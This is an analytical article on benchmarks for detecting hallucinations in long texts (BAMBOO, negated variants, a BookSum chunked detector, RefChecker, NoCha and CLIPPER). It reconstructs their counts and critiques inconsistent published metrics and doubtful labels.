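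The commercial models missed more hallucinations in the longer sets. The largest drop was in gpt-3.5's rejections on SenHallu, from 55 to 41, which is about the smallest drop that sampling error would not easily explain. The other drops, of five or six, could all be chance. The short and long sets also differ in their papers and false statements, not just in length.

A cleaner comparison keeps the statements and shortens the source. Dong and colleagues did this with the longer sets in three ways:

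- Truncation kept the first 3,000 tokens of the input.
- Retrieval split the paper into segments of 256 tokens and kept the ten most similar to the hypothesis, judged by an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that a program can compare them.
- Summarisation split the paper into chunks of 1,024 tokens, had the model summarise each in turn, and joined the summaries.

Versions of ChatGPT and Vicuna with ordinary input limits then judged the hypotheses from the shortened text. The table compares their F1 scores with those of the long-input versions, which read the full text.

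| What the model read | ChatGPT, SenHallu | ChatGPT, AbsHallu | Vicuna, SenHallu | Vicuna, AbsHallu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 76.7 | 71.4 | 66.9 | 66.7 |
| Retrieved segments | 78.3 | 71.2 | 67.6 | 66.7 |
| First 3,000 tokens | 74.1 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Summaries | 75.0 | 70.0 | 70.9 | 66.9 |

(Vicuna's full-text scores are another inconsistency, as the main results give 70.2 and 67.3.)

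With retrieval, ChatGPT received at most 2,560 tokens, about 40% of an average input, and its F1 on SenHallu rose by 1.6 points. If its recall stayed at 99%, it rejected about 46 hallucinated statements with retrieval, 41 with the full text, 35 with summaries and 32 with the truncated paper. These differences are small, and even with retrieval ChatGPT would have accepted more than half of the false statements. Retrieval should have helped more if input length was ChatGPT's main problem.

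Comparing scores on full and truncated papers reveals little about the effect of length when a detector accepts most statements by default. Truncation removed over half of an average paper, including the support for some true statements. A careful detector would have started rejecting those statements, which would have lowered its recall. A detector that accepts almost anything still gets them right, so its score barely changes. Vicuna on AbsHallu is the extreme case, with an F1 of 66.7 on both full and truncated papers. The first 3,000 tokens may also have contained more of the evidence than their share of the text suggests, because a paper's introduction tends to repeat the claims of its abstract.

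Dong and colleagues tested the role of length more directly on question answering. They gave the long-input ChatGPT only the passages needed for the answer, and its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about papers and meetings rose by only one to three points. They concluded that weak reasoning caused most of the errors, not failure to find the evidence. They did not run this test on hallucinations, where an inserted sentence often has no relevant passage to supply.

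HaluEval's results also suggest that models' trouble detecting false statements does not begin with long documents. ChatGPT approved most of the benchmark's false summaries of news articles, and its accuracy on the summarization task was 58.53%. This is roughly similar to gpt-3.5's balanced accuracy of 60% to 62.5% on AbsHallu, though the items and model versions differ.

### Where the instruction stands

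A prompt can give the instruction and the hypothesis before the paper, after it, or both. If they appear only before the paper, thousands of tokens separate them from the model's answer. Dong and colleagues tried all three arrangements. The first version of their paper gives precision and recall as well as F1 for SenHallu, so the counts can be reconstructed. The counts below are for the shorter set.

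| Model and position of the instruction | Supported statements accepted | Hallucinated statements rejected | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5, before the paper | 96 | 55 | 79.7 | 75.5% |
| gpt-3.5, after | 97 | 46 | 77.3 | 71.5% |
| gpt-3.5, both | 97 | 40 | 75.5 | 68.5% |
| Vicuna, before the paper | 99 | 18 | 70.5 | 58.5% |
| Vicuna, after | 87 | 51 | 73.7 | 69% |
| Vicuna, both | 67 | 66 | 66.7 | 66.5% |

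Vicuna's F1 varies by only seven points between the best and worst instruction positions, but its behaviour changes much more. With the instruction only before the paper, it accepted 181 of the 200 statements. With the instruction both before and after the paper, it accepted 101 and was right about two thirds of the time on both classes. Its F1 was then 66.7, the same as if it had accepted every statement. Choosing a prompt by F1 would therefore favour the first arrangement, even though Vicuna missed 82 of the 100 hallucinations with it.

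On the longer SenHallu set, Vicuna rejected no hallucinated statements when the instruction came first, nine when it came last and 15 when it came at both ends. ChatGLM2 rejected 12 or 13 in every arrangement. gpt-3.5 did best with the instruction first, on both the shorter and longer sets.

In the 2024 version, Dong and colleagues conclude that putting the instruction first typically lowers performance on hallucination detection. Their F1 scores support this only weakly. Across four models, two datasets and two lengths, moving the instruction from the beginning to the end raised F1 in 11 of 16 comparisons, lowered it in three and left it unchanged in two. Most of the changes were below two points, and two of the three decreases were for gpt-3.5 on SenHallu. The counts for Vicuna are stronger evidence that position matters, but they cover only one weak model. They also show that the prompt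 was partly responsible for Vicuna's tendency to accept everything.

### The same statements with "not" added

Seo and colleagues reused these items in 2025 to test how negation affects detection. They had GPT-4o insert "not" into each hypothesis, so that a supported statement became a hallucination and vice versa. For example, the claim about translated data now said that the models "do not offer competitive results". They then ran GPT-4o three times at different temperatures, a setting for how much the output varies, and kept only the items for which all three runs confirmed that both the meaning and the label had changed. The researchers also read the remaining items.

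Of the 200 items in each dataset, 152 remained in AbsHallu and 136 in SenHallu. The published scores imply that 61 of the 100 hallucinated statements remained in AbsHallu and 48 of 100 in SenHallu, compared with 91 and 88 of the supported ones. One would expect this gap if many of the hallucinated statements were insertions. If a paper never mentions a user study, "We ran a user study" and "We did not run a user study" are both unsupported, so adding "not" cannot turn the hallucination into a supported statement. The remaining items probably include a higher proportion of outright contradictions than the original sets, which may make them easier.

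Seo and colleagues tested four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and put two worked examples in the prompt. The next table gives F1, with balanced accuracy in brackets. The balanced accuracies are calculated from reconstructed counts. The F1 scores for Llama-3 on plain AbsHallu and Mistral on plain SenHallu are recalculated because the printed scores (72.7 and 75.9) do not match the precision and recall beside them.

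| Model | AbsHallu, plain | AbsHallu, negated | SenHallu, plain | SenHallu, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 66.0 (50%) | 44.9 (48%) | 72.7 (56%) | 40.0 (49%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 73.6 (49%) | 52.4 (48%) | 81.5 (60%) | 40.6 (44%) |
| Mistral-7B | 75.8 (52%) | 39.2 (41%) | 85.9 (72%) | 37.7 (45%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.4 (59%) | 29.9 (54%) | 87.7 (79%) | 22.2 (53%) |
| Accepting everything | 74.9 (50%) | 57.3 (50%) | 78.6 (50%) | 52.2 (50%) |

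F1 fell sharply after negation, with Qwen3-4B dropping from 87.7 to 22.2 on SenHallu, but part of the drop comes from a change in label balance rather than from how models read negation. Negation flipped every label, so supported statements went from the majority to the minority. A detector that accepted every statement both times would have lost 26 points on SenHallu. Balanced accuracy removes this effect, and it still fell wherever a model had been clearly better than chance. On SenHallu, it fell from 79% to 53% for Qwen3-4B and from 72% to 45% for Mistral.

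Scores below 50% mean that a model accepted false statements more often than true ones. Mistral accepted 68% of the negated AbsHallu statements that were false but only 49% of those that were true. This may be because the false ones match the paper more closely. Each is a true sentence with "not" added, while the true ones still contain whatever ChatGPT made up. A detector that gives little weight to "not" would therefore accept the false ones more often.

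Seo and colleagues conclude that negation biases models towards the answer "hallucinated". On BAMBOO's items, negation did move the models towards that answer, but three of the four still gave it too rarely. Together, the four models rejected 15% of the plain statements, of which 38% were hallucinated, and 50% of the negated ones, of which 62% were hallucinated. Only Qwen3-4B rejected too many negated statements, 247 of 288 when 179 were hallucinated. Some of the new labels are also open to dispute. The negated sentence about legal opinions denies that the method uses document structure to generate candidate summaries and then ranks them. It is labelled as supported, but the method does generate candidates and rank them, so a careful reader might well reject it.

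Qwen3-4B, a model from 2025, has the best scores on the plain statements. On SenHallu, it accepted 82 of the 88 supported statements and rejected 31 of the 48 hallucinated ones. On AbsHallu, it accepted all 91 supported statements but also 50 of the 61 hallucinated ones, which is not apparent from its F1 of 78.4. These results are hard to compare with those from 2023 because the items are a filtered selection, and because papers that were too new for gpt-3.5 to have seen may be in the training data of a 2025 model. Qwen3-4B was also small for its time and ran without its reasoning mode, so its scores are weak evidence of what the strongest current models would achieve.

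## Book summaries with one false sentence added or rewritten

BAMBOO's altered abstracts were harder than its single sentences, perhaps because true sentences surrounded the false one. In 2025, Liu and colleagues built a similar test from summaries of book chapters, each about 380 words long. GPT-4o altered one sentence in about half of the summaries. Liu and colleagues also built a small detector and reported that it clearly outperforms GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model from 2024. However, the precision and recall they reported are almost the same for both, and not far above chance.

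### Two prompts for GPT-4o

The chapters come from BookSum, a 2022 dataset that pairs passages from books with summaries by experts. A chapter has 5,101 tokens on average, or between nine and ten pages of the harbour report, and a summary has 505. Liu and colleagues gave each summary a 50% chance of receiving a hallucination and then chose one of two prompts at random:

- For an insertion, GPT-4o had to add a complete sentence that is on topic but "introduces some new information you make up".
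- For a contradiction, it had to rewrite one sentence so that it "utterly contradicts" the original.

| Split | Summaries | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 5,653 | 51% |
| Development | 854 | 48% |
| Test | 950 | 52% |

Both prompts mention only a paragraph, so GPT-4o apparently saw the summary but not the chapter. An added sentence labeled false may therefore be true, because a summary leaves out most of its chapter and a plausible invention could happen to match something in the omitted part.

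The example insertion that Liu and colleagues print is doubtful for a related reason. GPT-4o added it to a summary of chapter 10 of Machiavelli's *The Prince*, on how princes should defend their cities. The inserted sentence says that a well-designed urban area can be a formidable defence, with "strategically placed fortifications and supply depots". The original summary already describes German cities with moats, walls, artillery and public warehouses of food and fuel, so the insertion adds so little that a detector could reasonably accept it.

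In the printed example of a contradiction, GPT-4o changed "useless" to "essential" in a summary's description of Machiavelli's view of mercenaries. The label is correct, but the rest of the summary still describes mercenaries as unreliable, lazy and expensive, so a detector could detect the conflict without reading the chapter.

Even the experts' sentences are not always faithful. The same summary claims that Carthage relied on mercenaries and then lost to Philip of Macedon. In *The Prince*, Thebes loses its liberty to Philip after hiring him as a captain, while Carthage is harmed by its own mercenaries. If GPT-4o had not altered this summary, it would have entered the dataset as faithful.

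GPT-4o returned the whole summary each time, and in the chapter 10 example it also added a missing question mark and missing quotation marks. Only the hallucinated summaries went through GPT-4o, so a trained detector could learn to associate correct punctuation with hallucination.

### Fluent sentences and correct labels

Liu and colleagues considered it too costly to check the dataset by hand, since someone would have to read the chapters. They measured perplexity instead, which indicates how well a language model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens,

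perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(wᵢ))

where P(wᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it. A perplexity of 18 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among 18 equally likely tokens. Using Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, Liu and colleagues found an average of 18.52 for the original summaries and 18.26 after injection. They took the slight drop as a sign of high quality.

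The drop shows that the altered summaries are about as fluent as the originals. It isn't evidence that the labels are right, because the perplexity calculation uses only the summary. "The north pier reopened in June 2019" and "The north pier reopened in November 2019" should have nearly the same perplexity, whichever one the harbour report supports. An "invented" sentence that happened to be true would pass this check just as easily.

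An earlier anonymous draft by Liu and colleagues describes a human check that the final paper omits. They judged 20 random summaries themselves and agreed with the labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.9, which corresponds to 19 matches out of 20 if the sample was evenly split. That is reassuring, but the sample is so small that the true error rate could be anywhere from near zero to about 25%.

### A detector that reads in chunks

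The 512-token limit of BERT and its relatives covers only about a tenth of an average chapter. It exists because of attention, the operation through which each token draws on the others. Its cost grows with the square of the length, since every token is compared with every other. Liu and colleagues get around this by dividing the text:

1. They cut the chapter into at most 32 chunks of 256 tokens and the summary into at most eight. An average chapter fills 20 chunks and an average summary two.
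2. RoBERTa-large, an improved version of BERT, reads each chunk separately and turns it into one vector, a list of numbers that represents the chunk as a whole.
3. A further attention layer takes all the vectors together, with a marker between those of the chapter and those of the summary. During training, this layer learns which chunks matter for the verdict.
4. An extra vector at the start of the sequence collects information from all the others. This is the pooling step, and a classifier turns the result into a label.

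Full attention over all 40 chunks, or 10,240 tokens, would compare about 105 million pairs of tokens. Attention within each 256-token chunk compares only about 2.6 million pairs in total (40 × 256²), and the layer that combines the chunks adds fewer than 2,000. The detector needs no pre-training on long texts, and Liu and colleagues used only the first 1,000 training examples.

The drawback of this saving is that RoBERTa compresses each chunk into a vector before the chunk is compared with the summary, so the detector never compares the words of the two texts directly. If the vector loses the month in which a pier reopened, for example, the later layer cannot recover it. An ordinary NLI model reads the passage and the sentence together, and Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) give this as their reason for using one in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination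 Detection*.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their detector needs training data from its target domain and that they did not test it on longer texts. *LongNovel* (2026) later built sources of 16,000 to 100,000 tokens from books.

### Six systems close to chance

Liu and colleagues compared the new detector with five other methods. Two are HAT and Longformer, encoder models for long texts, which they trained on their dataset. AlignScore is a RoBERTa model trained on 4.7 million examples from seven tasks, such as NLI and fact verification. They used it without further training. RefChecker splits a summary into claims and has a language model check each one. The last method is a single prompt telling a language model to answer "unfaithful" if the summary contradicts the document or adds anything "not present or implied". That wording covers insertions, unlike BAMBOO's choice between "entails"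 and "contradicts".

This last system appears as "GPT-4o" in the results table, but according to the text it was GPT-4o-mini, which also did both steps of RefChecker. GPT-4o wrote the false sentences and was not tested.

| System | Summaries per second | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| New detector | 18.62 | 54.50% | 73.19% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.79 | 53.11% | 78.68% |
| RefChecker | 0.15 | 52.13% | 51.21% |
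| AlignScore | 1.44 | 50.09% | 60.00% |
| HAT | 41.01 | 48.42% | 70.55% |
| Longformer | 18.15 | 47.89% | 87.47% |

The new detector is over 20 times as fast as GPT-4o-mini, though it ran on eight GPUs while GPT-4o-mini's speed depended on OpenAI's servers.

The precision figures are hard to judge without the size of the positive class, because flagging everything would give a precision equal to that class's share of the items. The recall figures suggest that the class is 455 of the 950 items, or 47.9%. Recall is a whole number of items divided by the size of the positive class, and all six values fit a class of 455. The new detector's 73.19%, for example, is 333 out of 455. If the class were instead the 494 hallucinated summaries (52%), the nearest possible values would be 73.08% and 73.28%. The best system's precision would then be only 2.5 points better than flagging everything.

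Always answering positive therefore gives a precision of 47.9%, the same as Longformer's, and an F1 of 64.8%, higher than that of any of the six systems. The next highest F1 scores are GPT-4o-mini's 63.4% and the new detector's 62.5%.

Which class is positive remains unclear. The paper reports that 52% of the summaries are hallucinated, which would leave about 455 faithful ones, so "faithful" seems to be the positive class. But Liu and colleagues use the label 1 for hallucination in their code's documentation, and scoring software usually treats 1 as positive. If "faithful" is positive, GPT-4o-mini accepted 79% of the faithful summaries and 64% of the hallucinated ones, so it was too lenient. If "hallucinated" is positive, it flagged 79% of the hallucinated summaries and 64% of the faithful ones, so it was too suspicious.

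### Figures that do not agree

Liu and colleagues publish balanced accuracy and MCC for three systems. A reader can also calculate both metrics from precision, recall and the class sizes, without knowing which class is positive.

| System | Balanced accuracy, calculated | Balanced accuracy, published | MCC, calculated | MCC, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAT | 50.7% | – | 0.02 | – |
| Longformer | 50.0% | – | 0.00 | – |
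| AlignScore | 52.5% | – | 0.05 | – |
| RefChecker | 53.99% | 53.99% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.42% | 57.42% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| New detector | 58.5% | 67.22% | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Calculating balanced accuracy from precision, recall and the class sizes reproduces the published values for RefChecker and GPT-4o-mini, which confirms the class sizes. For the new detector, the result is almost nine points lower than the published value. Different class sizes would not explain the gap. If the positive class were 52%, for example, the same precision and recall would give a balanced accuracy of 53.5%.

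The new detector's two published scores are also inconsistent with each other. The test set is split almost evenly, so a balanced accuracy of 67.22% implies an MCC of at least 0.34, but the published MCC is 0.26. Both scores could be correct only if one class made up no more than about 17% of the items. Changing the decision threshold could raise balanced accuracy but would not resolve the inconsistency.

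The cause is unknown. The code documentation describes a test set of 1,142 summaries, half of them hallucinated, but the test set in the paper by Liu and colleagues has 950, so there may be more than one version of the data. Neither the documentation nor the paper's conference record mentions a correction.

The discrepancy affects the paper's main claim. The earlier draft reported the same precision and recall but no balanced accuracy or MCC, and it claimed only that the new detector performs "on par" with systems based on language models. The final version claims that the detector significantly outperforms them. If the precision and recall are right, the detector leads GPT-4o-mini by about one point of balanced accuracy, and each score has a margin of error of about three points. In that case, the draft's conclusion fits the evidence better, and the detector's real advantage is speed.

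These results are also weak evidence of how well a strong language model can check a chapter summary, because GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024. Some labels are probably wrong, and Liu and colleagues do not report separate scores for insertions and contradictions.

### Checking one claim at a time

A single verdict on a summary does not show where the error is, and one false sentence may go unnoticed among twenty true ones. Hu, Ru and colleagues (2024), in *RefChecker*, address both problems by splitting the text into claims. A language model, the extractor, turns the text into triplets of the form (subject, relation, object). The harbour sentence "The authority closed the pier in March and reopened it in November" might become:

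- (authority, closed the pier in, March)
- (authority, reopened the pier in, November)

Another model, the checker, compares each triplet with the source and labels it as entailment, neutral or contradiction. If someone changes "November" to "June", only the triplet about the reopening becomes false, and the checker can assess it separately from the others.

RefChecker then has to combine the separate labels into one verdict. Its documentation, PyPI's *RefChecker for Fine-grained Hallucination Detection*, describes three rules. The strict rule labels the whole text a contradiction if any triplet is one, and an entailment only if every triplet is. The soft rule gives the share of each label, and the majority rule picks the most common one. Liu and colleagues do not report which they used. The majority rule would be useless for their summaries, because one false claim among fifteen would not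 change the most common label. The soft rule is not much better suited, because that claim would change the shares by only seven percentage points.

Extraction also introduces errors. In a human check of 30 responses, Hu and colleagues found that GPT-4 captured 92.2% of the claims. If it misses the injected sentence, the checker never receives it. Triplets can also omit details, such as dates, that determine whether a claim is true. Hu and colleagues give the example (Trump, president of, US), which was true in 2018 and false in 2022. Likewise, (authority, reopened, pier) would be true even if the summary gave the wrong month.

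### How false alarms add up

Under the strict rule, a faithful summary passes only if the checker accepts every claim in it. Suppose the checker wrongly rejects a true claim with probability *a*, independently each time. A faithful summary with *n* claims then gets flagged with probability

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

If a checker wrongly flags 5% of true claims and rejects any summary with a flagged claim, it would reject 54% of faithful summaries that contain 15 claims. This figure is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, which assumes the errors are independent.

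| Claims in the summary | False alarm rate of 1% per claim | False alarm rate of 5% per claim |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 15 | 14% | 54% |
| 27 | 24% | 75% |

Hu and colleagues annotated 11,000 claim triplets from 2,100 responses, or about five claims per response. Longer texts contain many more. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual check of 410 claims from 15 answers, or about 27 per answer. A BookSum summary of 380 words could easily contain 15. To keep the false alarm rate for such a summary at 5%, the checker could wrongly reject only about one true claim in 300.

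The same accumulation of false alarms also inflates recall when "hallucinated" is the positive class. Suppose one of the 15 claims is false and the checker catches it 70% of the time. The chance that it flags the summary is 1 − 0.3 × 0.95¹⁴, or 85%, because a false alarm about any of the 14 true claims also counts as a success. On a balanced set, precision would be 61%. The checker's balanced accuracy is 82.5% for single claims but only 66% for whole summaries.

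Real mistakes are not independent. If a checker misunderstands one scene, it may reject four claims about that scene in the same summary, but those four false alarms make only one verdict wrong. So 54% is probably too high for a checker with that error rate, though the probability still rises with the number of claims.

HallDetect, a detector from Oukelmoun and colleagues (2026), shows a similar pattern on real summaries of news articles of 700 to 800 words. A language model splits the summary into claims, and an NLI model compares each claim with the whole article and with progressively smaller pieces of it. If the best evidence against any claim is at least as strong as the best evidence for it, HallDetect flags the summary. It flagged 96% to 100% of the hallucinated summaries (recall), and 58% to 64% of the summaries it flagged were hallucinated (precision), depending on which language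 model extracted the claims. The same NLI model, given the whole article and the whole summary at once, had a recall of 52% and a precision of 83%. Splitting the summary found many more hallucinations but also raised many more false alarms, although part of the difference may come from splitting the article too.

Pronouns were one cause of the false alarms. "It reopened in November" is clear in a summary about the pier, but on its own, "it" could refer to anything. If the harbour report also mentions a fish market that reopened in April, the checker may report a contradiction. In a manual check, *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* found only 13 such unclear claims out of 410, but that is almost one per answer, and under the strict rule a single one can be enough to flag the answer.

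Studies disagree on whether splitting text into smaller claims before checking it is worthwhile. Hu and colleagues compared seven checkers and found that checking triplets instead of the whole response raised macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, by about ten points. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that splitting a claim into two to four smaller facts made almost no difference to GPT-4's performance but made checking two to four times as expensive. The results may differ because splitting helps weaker checkers, which lose track of details in a long text, but does little for stronger ones.

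On the BookSum summaries, RefChecker had a balanced accuracy of 54.0%, compared with 57.4% for a single prompt to the same model, and took about five times as long. The difference in accuracy is small enough to be due to chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that checking claims separately may be less effective when the source is long. Another possible reason is that false alarms accumulate across claims. RefChecker flagged 43% or 49% of the faithful summaries, depending on which class is positive. If each summary has 15 claims, the strict rule applies and errors are independent, a false alarm rate of about 4% per claim would be enough to produce this. That effect depends on the length of the summary, so it could occur even with a one-page source.

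## Matched true and false claims about whole novels in NoCha and CLIPPER

Liu and colleagues thought checking their labels by hand would be too costly, because someone would have had to read the chapters. In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by hiring people who had already read the books. Their test, NoCha (for "a novel challenge"), has 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books. Each pair contains one true claim and one false claim, and a model gets credit only if it labels both correctly. In *CLIPPER*, Pham, Chang and Iyyer (2025) had a language model write similar pairs, for about five cents a claim instead of $1.70, and used them to train small models.

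### Pairs written by readers

All but four of NoCha's books came out in 2023 or 2024, so models at the time had probably seen few reviews or plot summaries of them. The average book has 127,000 tokens, four times as many as the harbour report, and the longest has 336,000.

The 23 readers wrote pairs of claims, first a true claim about a book and then a false one about the same events, so that accepting one means rejecting the other. Their guidelines were to keep part of the false claim true and to avoid random name swaps, which are more or less what FactCC's program produces. In about 30% of the pairs, a language model wrote one claim and the reader then wrote its counterpart.

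The example on NoCha's leaderboard page comes from *The Tainted Cup*, a mystery novel. The true claim is that a character called Nusis, despite her skills, cannot work out what type of portal a certain key opens. The false claim is that she can. She fails because the "key" is really the cure for a poison, as the novel eventually reveals. The true claim also mentions that the key was found in a wooden chest, and one model rejected the claim, giving as its reason that this detail was wrong. It rejected the false claim too, but this time its explanation did not dispute the chest. If each claim counted separately, the model would get half marks for this pair.

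To check the labels, Karpinska and colleagues had other readers of six of the books judge 152 claims. These readers agreed with the original label on 148, or 97.4%. The four disagreements came from two pairs. In one, the second reader was wrong about how long a couple had been engaged. In the other, the claims' writer had confused *The Great Gatsby* with the film, so the check found one bad pair out of 76. Two of the researchers also read all the pairs and asked the claim writers about anything unclear.

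### The arithmetic of pairs

Each prompt contains the whole book and only one of the two claims. The model must explain its decision in at most one paragraph, then answer TRUE if the entire claim is true or FALSE if any part is false.

A model that always answers "true" scores 50% on single claims but 0% on pairs. LongChat accepted 199 of the 200 statements in one of BAMBOO's sets, so it could have got at most one pair right if those statements had been matched.

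Now suppose a model ignores the book and answers "true" with probability *p*, independently each time. It gets a pair right if it answers "true" to the true claim and "false" to the false one, which has the probability

p × (1 − p)

For a coin flip this is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. Any other value of *p* gives less, for example 16% if the model answers "true" four times out of five.

For a model that does better than guessing, pair accuracy also depends on how its errors are distributed across pairs. If it labels 80% of the true claims and 80% of the false claims correctly, its pair accuracy is 80% if it always gets both claims in a pair right or both wrong, 64% if its errors on the two claims are independent, and 60% if it never gets both wrong. In general, if *t* is the share of true claims it labels correctly and *f* the share of false ones, pair accuracy is at least *t* + *f* − 1 and at most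 the smaller of *t* and *f*.

### The results of 2024

Karpinska and colleagues tested eleven models in 2024, all of them now obsolete. Besides pair accuracy, they published the number of true and false claims that each model labelled correctly, so the other outcomes for each model's pairs can be calculated by subtraction. GPT-4o, for example, labelled 478 of 617 true claims correctly. In 344 of those 478 pairs it also labelled the false claim correctly, and in the other 134 it accepted both claims. The table shows the six commercial models and Command R, the best open model tested.

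| Model | Pair accuracy | "True" to both | "False" to both | Both wrong | Single claims correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 22% | 20% | 2% | 76.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 49.4% | 33% | 15% | 3% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48.1% | 12% | 36% | 4% | 71.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.0% | 14% | 42% | 2% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.2% | 17% | 39% | 4% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 34.2% | 17% | 44% | 4% | 64.9% |
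| Command R | 22.5% | 52% | 22% | 4% | 59.3% |

The models did not all judge the same books, because some books were too long for some models and the Gemini models refused to process nearly half the claims. On the 354 pairs that all six commercial models labelled, the top three stay in the same order, and GPT-4o scores 58.2%.

Nearly all of GPT-4o's failures came from giving both claims in a pair the same label. When it gave them different labels, it labeled both correctly in 344 of 359 pairs (96%).

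This also changes the meaning of a pair score below 25%. Karpinska and colleagues describe all five open models as performing below chance, which is true of their scores on pairs. Command R scored below chance because it usually gave the two similar claims in a pair the same label, while random guessing would do so only half the time. It still labelled 59% of single claims correctly, and when it gave the two claims different labels, it was right in 100 of 117 pairs.

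By February 2025, the best score on NoCha had risen to 67.4%, according to Pham and colleagues. OpenAI's o1-preview achieved it, but that early reasoning model is long out of date, so the score is weak evidence of what current models can do.

### Misses and false alarms

The models tested in BAMBOO mostly accepted everything, but four of the six commercial models tested on NoCha tended to reject claims. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 45% of the true ones, including a claim that a ghost in a Nora Roberts novel is benevolent. The model wrote that the ghost plays music and helps the heroine, but rejected the claim because the book never explicitly calls her benevolent. A reader would infer that she is, so the book supports the claim by the usual standard of entailment.

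Pair accuracy doesn't show this difference between models. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro are only about one point apart on it, but Opus caught 65% of the false claims and wrongly rejected 18% of the true ones, while Gemini caught 84% and wrongly rejected 40%. At these rates, if each checked 1,000 claims of which 50 were false, Opus would catch 32 of the false claims and raise 169 false alarms, while Gemini would catch 42 and raise 383. Anyone choosing between them for actual use would need these figures rather than the pair scores.

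In real use, detectors don't get matched pairs of sentences. If a model writes that the north pier reopened in June, the detector doesn't also see a version that says "November". Seeing both would make the task easier, because the detector would only have to choose the better one. Pair accuracy also differs from the probability that a model will judge a given sentence correctly. GPT-4o judged 77% of single claims correctly, while its pair accuracy was 56%.

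NoCha's pairs also leave out insertions such as the fishermen's protest, because each false claim must conflict with a true claim about the same events and so contradicts the book. The model is prompted to judge whether any part of the claim is false, with no instruction for details the book doesn't mention.

A model can label a claim correctly but give a bad reason. Three of the researchers checked the explanations that accompanied correct labels for books they had read. They found errors in 17% of Claude 3 Opus's explanations, 22% of GPT-4o's and 66% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's. In one case, GPT-4o correctly rejected a claim about a thriller but supported its decision with a hallucinated quotation from the book.

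### Evidence spread across a book

For 121 of the pairs, readers recorded how much of the book was needed to judge both claims. One or two sentences were enough for 12% of these pairs, 40% needed a longer passage, and 48% needed evidence from different parts of the book. The six commercial models' average pair accuracy was 59.8% when one or two sentences were enough, 47.6% when a longer passage was needed, and 41.6% when the evidence was scattered. This trend is plausible but uncertain, because some models don't show it and only 15 pairs are in the first group. For example, GPT-4 Turbo did as well on pairs with scattered evidence as on those that needed only one or two sentences.

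The 59.8% is low compared with results on "needle in a haystack" tests, in which a model has to find a sentence planted in a long text. An earlier version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 100% on a simple test of this kind at 128,000 tokens. A planted sentence often has nothing to do with the text around it, which makes it easier to find than a sentence in a novel, where the surrounding sentences are about the same people.

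Karpinska and colleagues also gave GPT-4o excerpts instead of the whole book. The BM25 search algorithm ranked excerpts of about 285 words by the words they shared with the claim, and GPT-4o received the top 5, 25 or 50.

| What GPT-4o read | Pair accuracy | True claims accepted | False claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 excerpts | 28.2% | 33.7% | 90.0% |
| 25 excerpts | 44.1% | 57.5% | 81.7% |
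| 50 excerpts | 49.7% | 65.7% | 79.6% |
| Whole book | 55.8% | 77.5% | 75.9% |

(The last row covers only the 617 pairs about books short enough for GPT-4o.) With five excerpts, GPT-4o caught 90% of the false claims, but only because it rejected most claims, true or false. A careful detector should reject claims when the evidence is missing, and GPT-4o did so, unlike the BAMBOO models that read truncated papers. With fifty excerpts, which contain 17% of an average book, GPT-4o outscored every other model reading the whole text.

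The cleanest test of how length affects accuracy used four collections of short pieces. Karpinska and colleagues gave the models the same claims with either the whole collection or only the piece the claim was about, which averaged 8,500 tokens, so only the amount of irrelevant text changed. Claude 3 Opus got 44 of 69 pairs right with the single piece and 26 with the collection, mostly because it rejected fewer false claims (43, down from 56). Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped from 35 pairs to 27, mainly because it rejected more true claims. The Gemini models' results changed little.

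But length was only part of the problem. GPT-4o, the best model, still failed on a third of the pairs when it was given only the relevant piece of the book. Accuracy also did not clearly depend on the length of the book, and for the commercial models the correlation was close to zero.

### Pairs written from outlines

Hiring readers to write the thousands of pairs needed for training is impractical, so Pham and colleagues tried giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet an entire book and asking it for true and false claims. They checked 52 of the claims by hand, using six novels they knew well, and found that only 14 were free of faults.

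Their own method, CLIPPER, compresses the book first:

1. GPT-4o summarises the whole book in about 600 tokens.
2. Claude goes through the book chapter by chapter and writes an outline of each, with a synopsis, at most seven main events and a list of characters. Together the outlines have about 8,700 tokens, a tenth of the average book.
3. Claude writes a true claim from two or three events in the outlines, and a false version that changes one detail while keeping the length and structure similar. It also explains each label and names the chapters involved. Half of the claims combine events from several chapters and half stay within one.
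4. A model removes duplicates, which make up 59% of the claims, and GPT-4o compares the rest with the outlines and discards another 2%.

The researchers checked 66 of these claims in the same way:

| Fault | Claims written from the full text (52) | Claims written from outlines (66) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label or invalid pair | 6 (11.5%) | 6 (9.1%) |
| Explanation cites the wrong chapters | 15 (28.9%) | 3 (4.6%) |
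| Claim quotes the book or names the chapter | 8 (15.4%) | 0 |
| Duplicate of another claim | 9 (17.3%) | 2 (3.0%) |
| No fault | 14 (26.9%) | 55 (83.3%) |

Compression made the data much cleaner, mainly by improving the explanations and reducing the number of duplicates and claims that revealed where to look. These improvements make sense, because the outlines show which chapter each event belongs to, and instructions are easier for Claude to follow with 9,000 tokens of input than with 90,000. There is little evidence that the labels improved, since each sample had six invalid claims and the difference between 11.5% and 9.1% could easily be chance.

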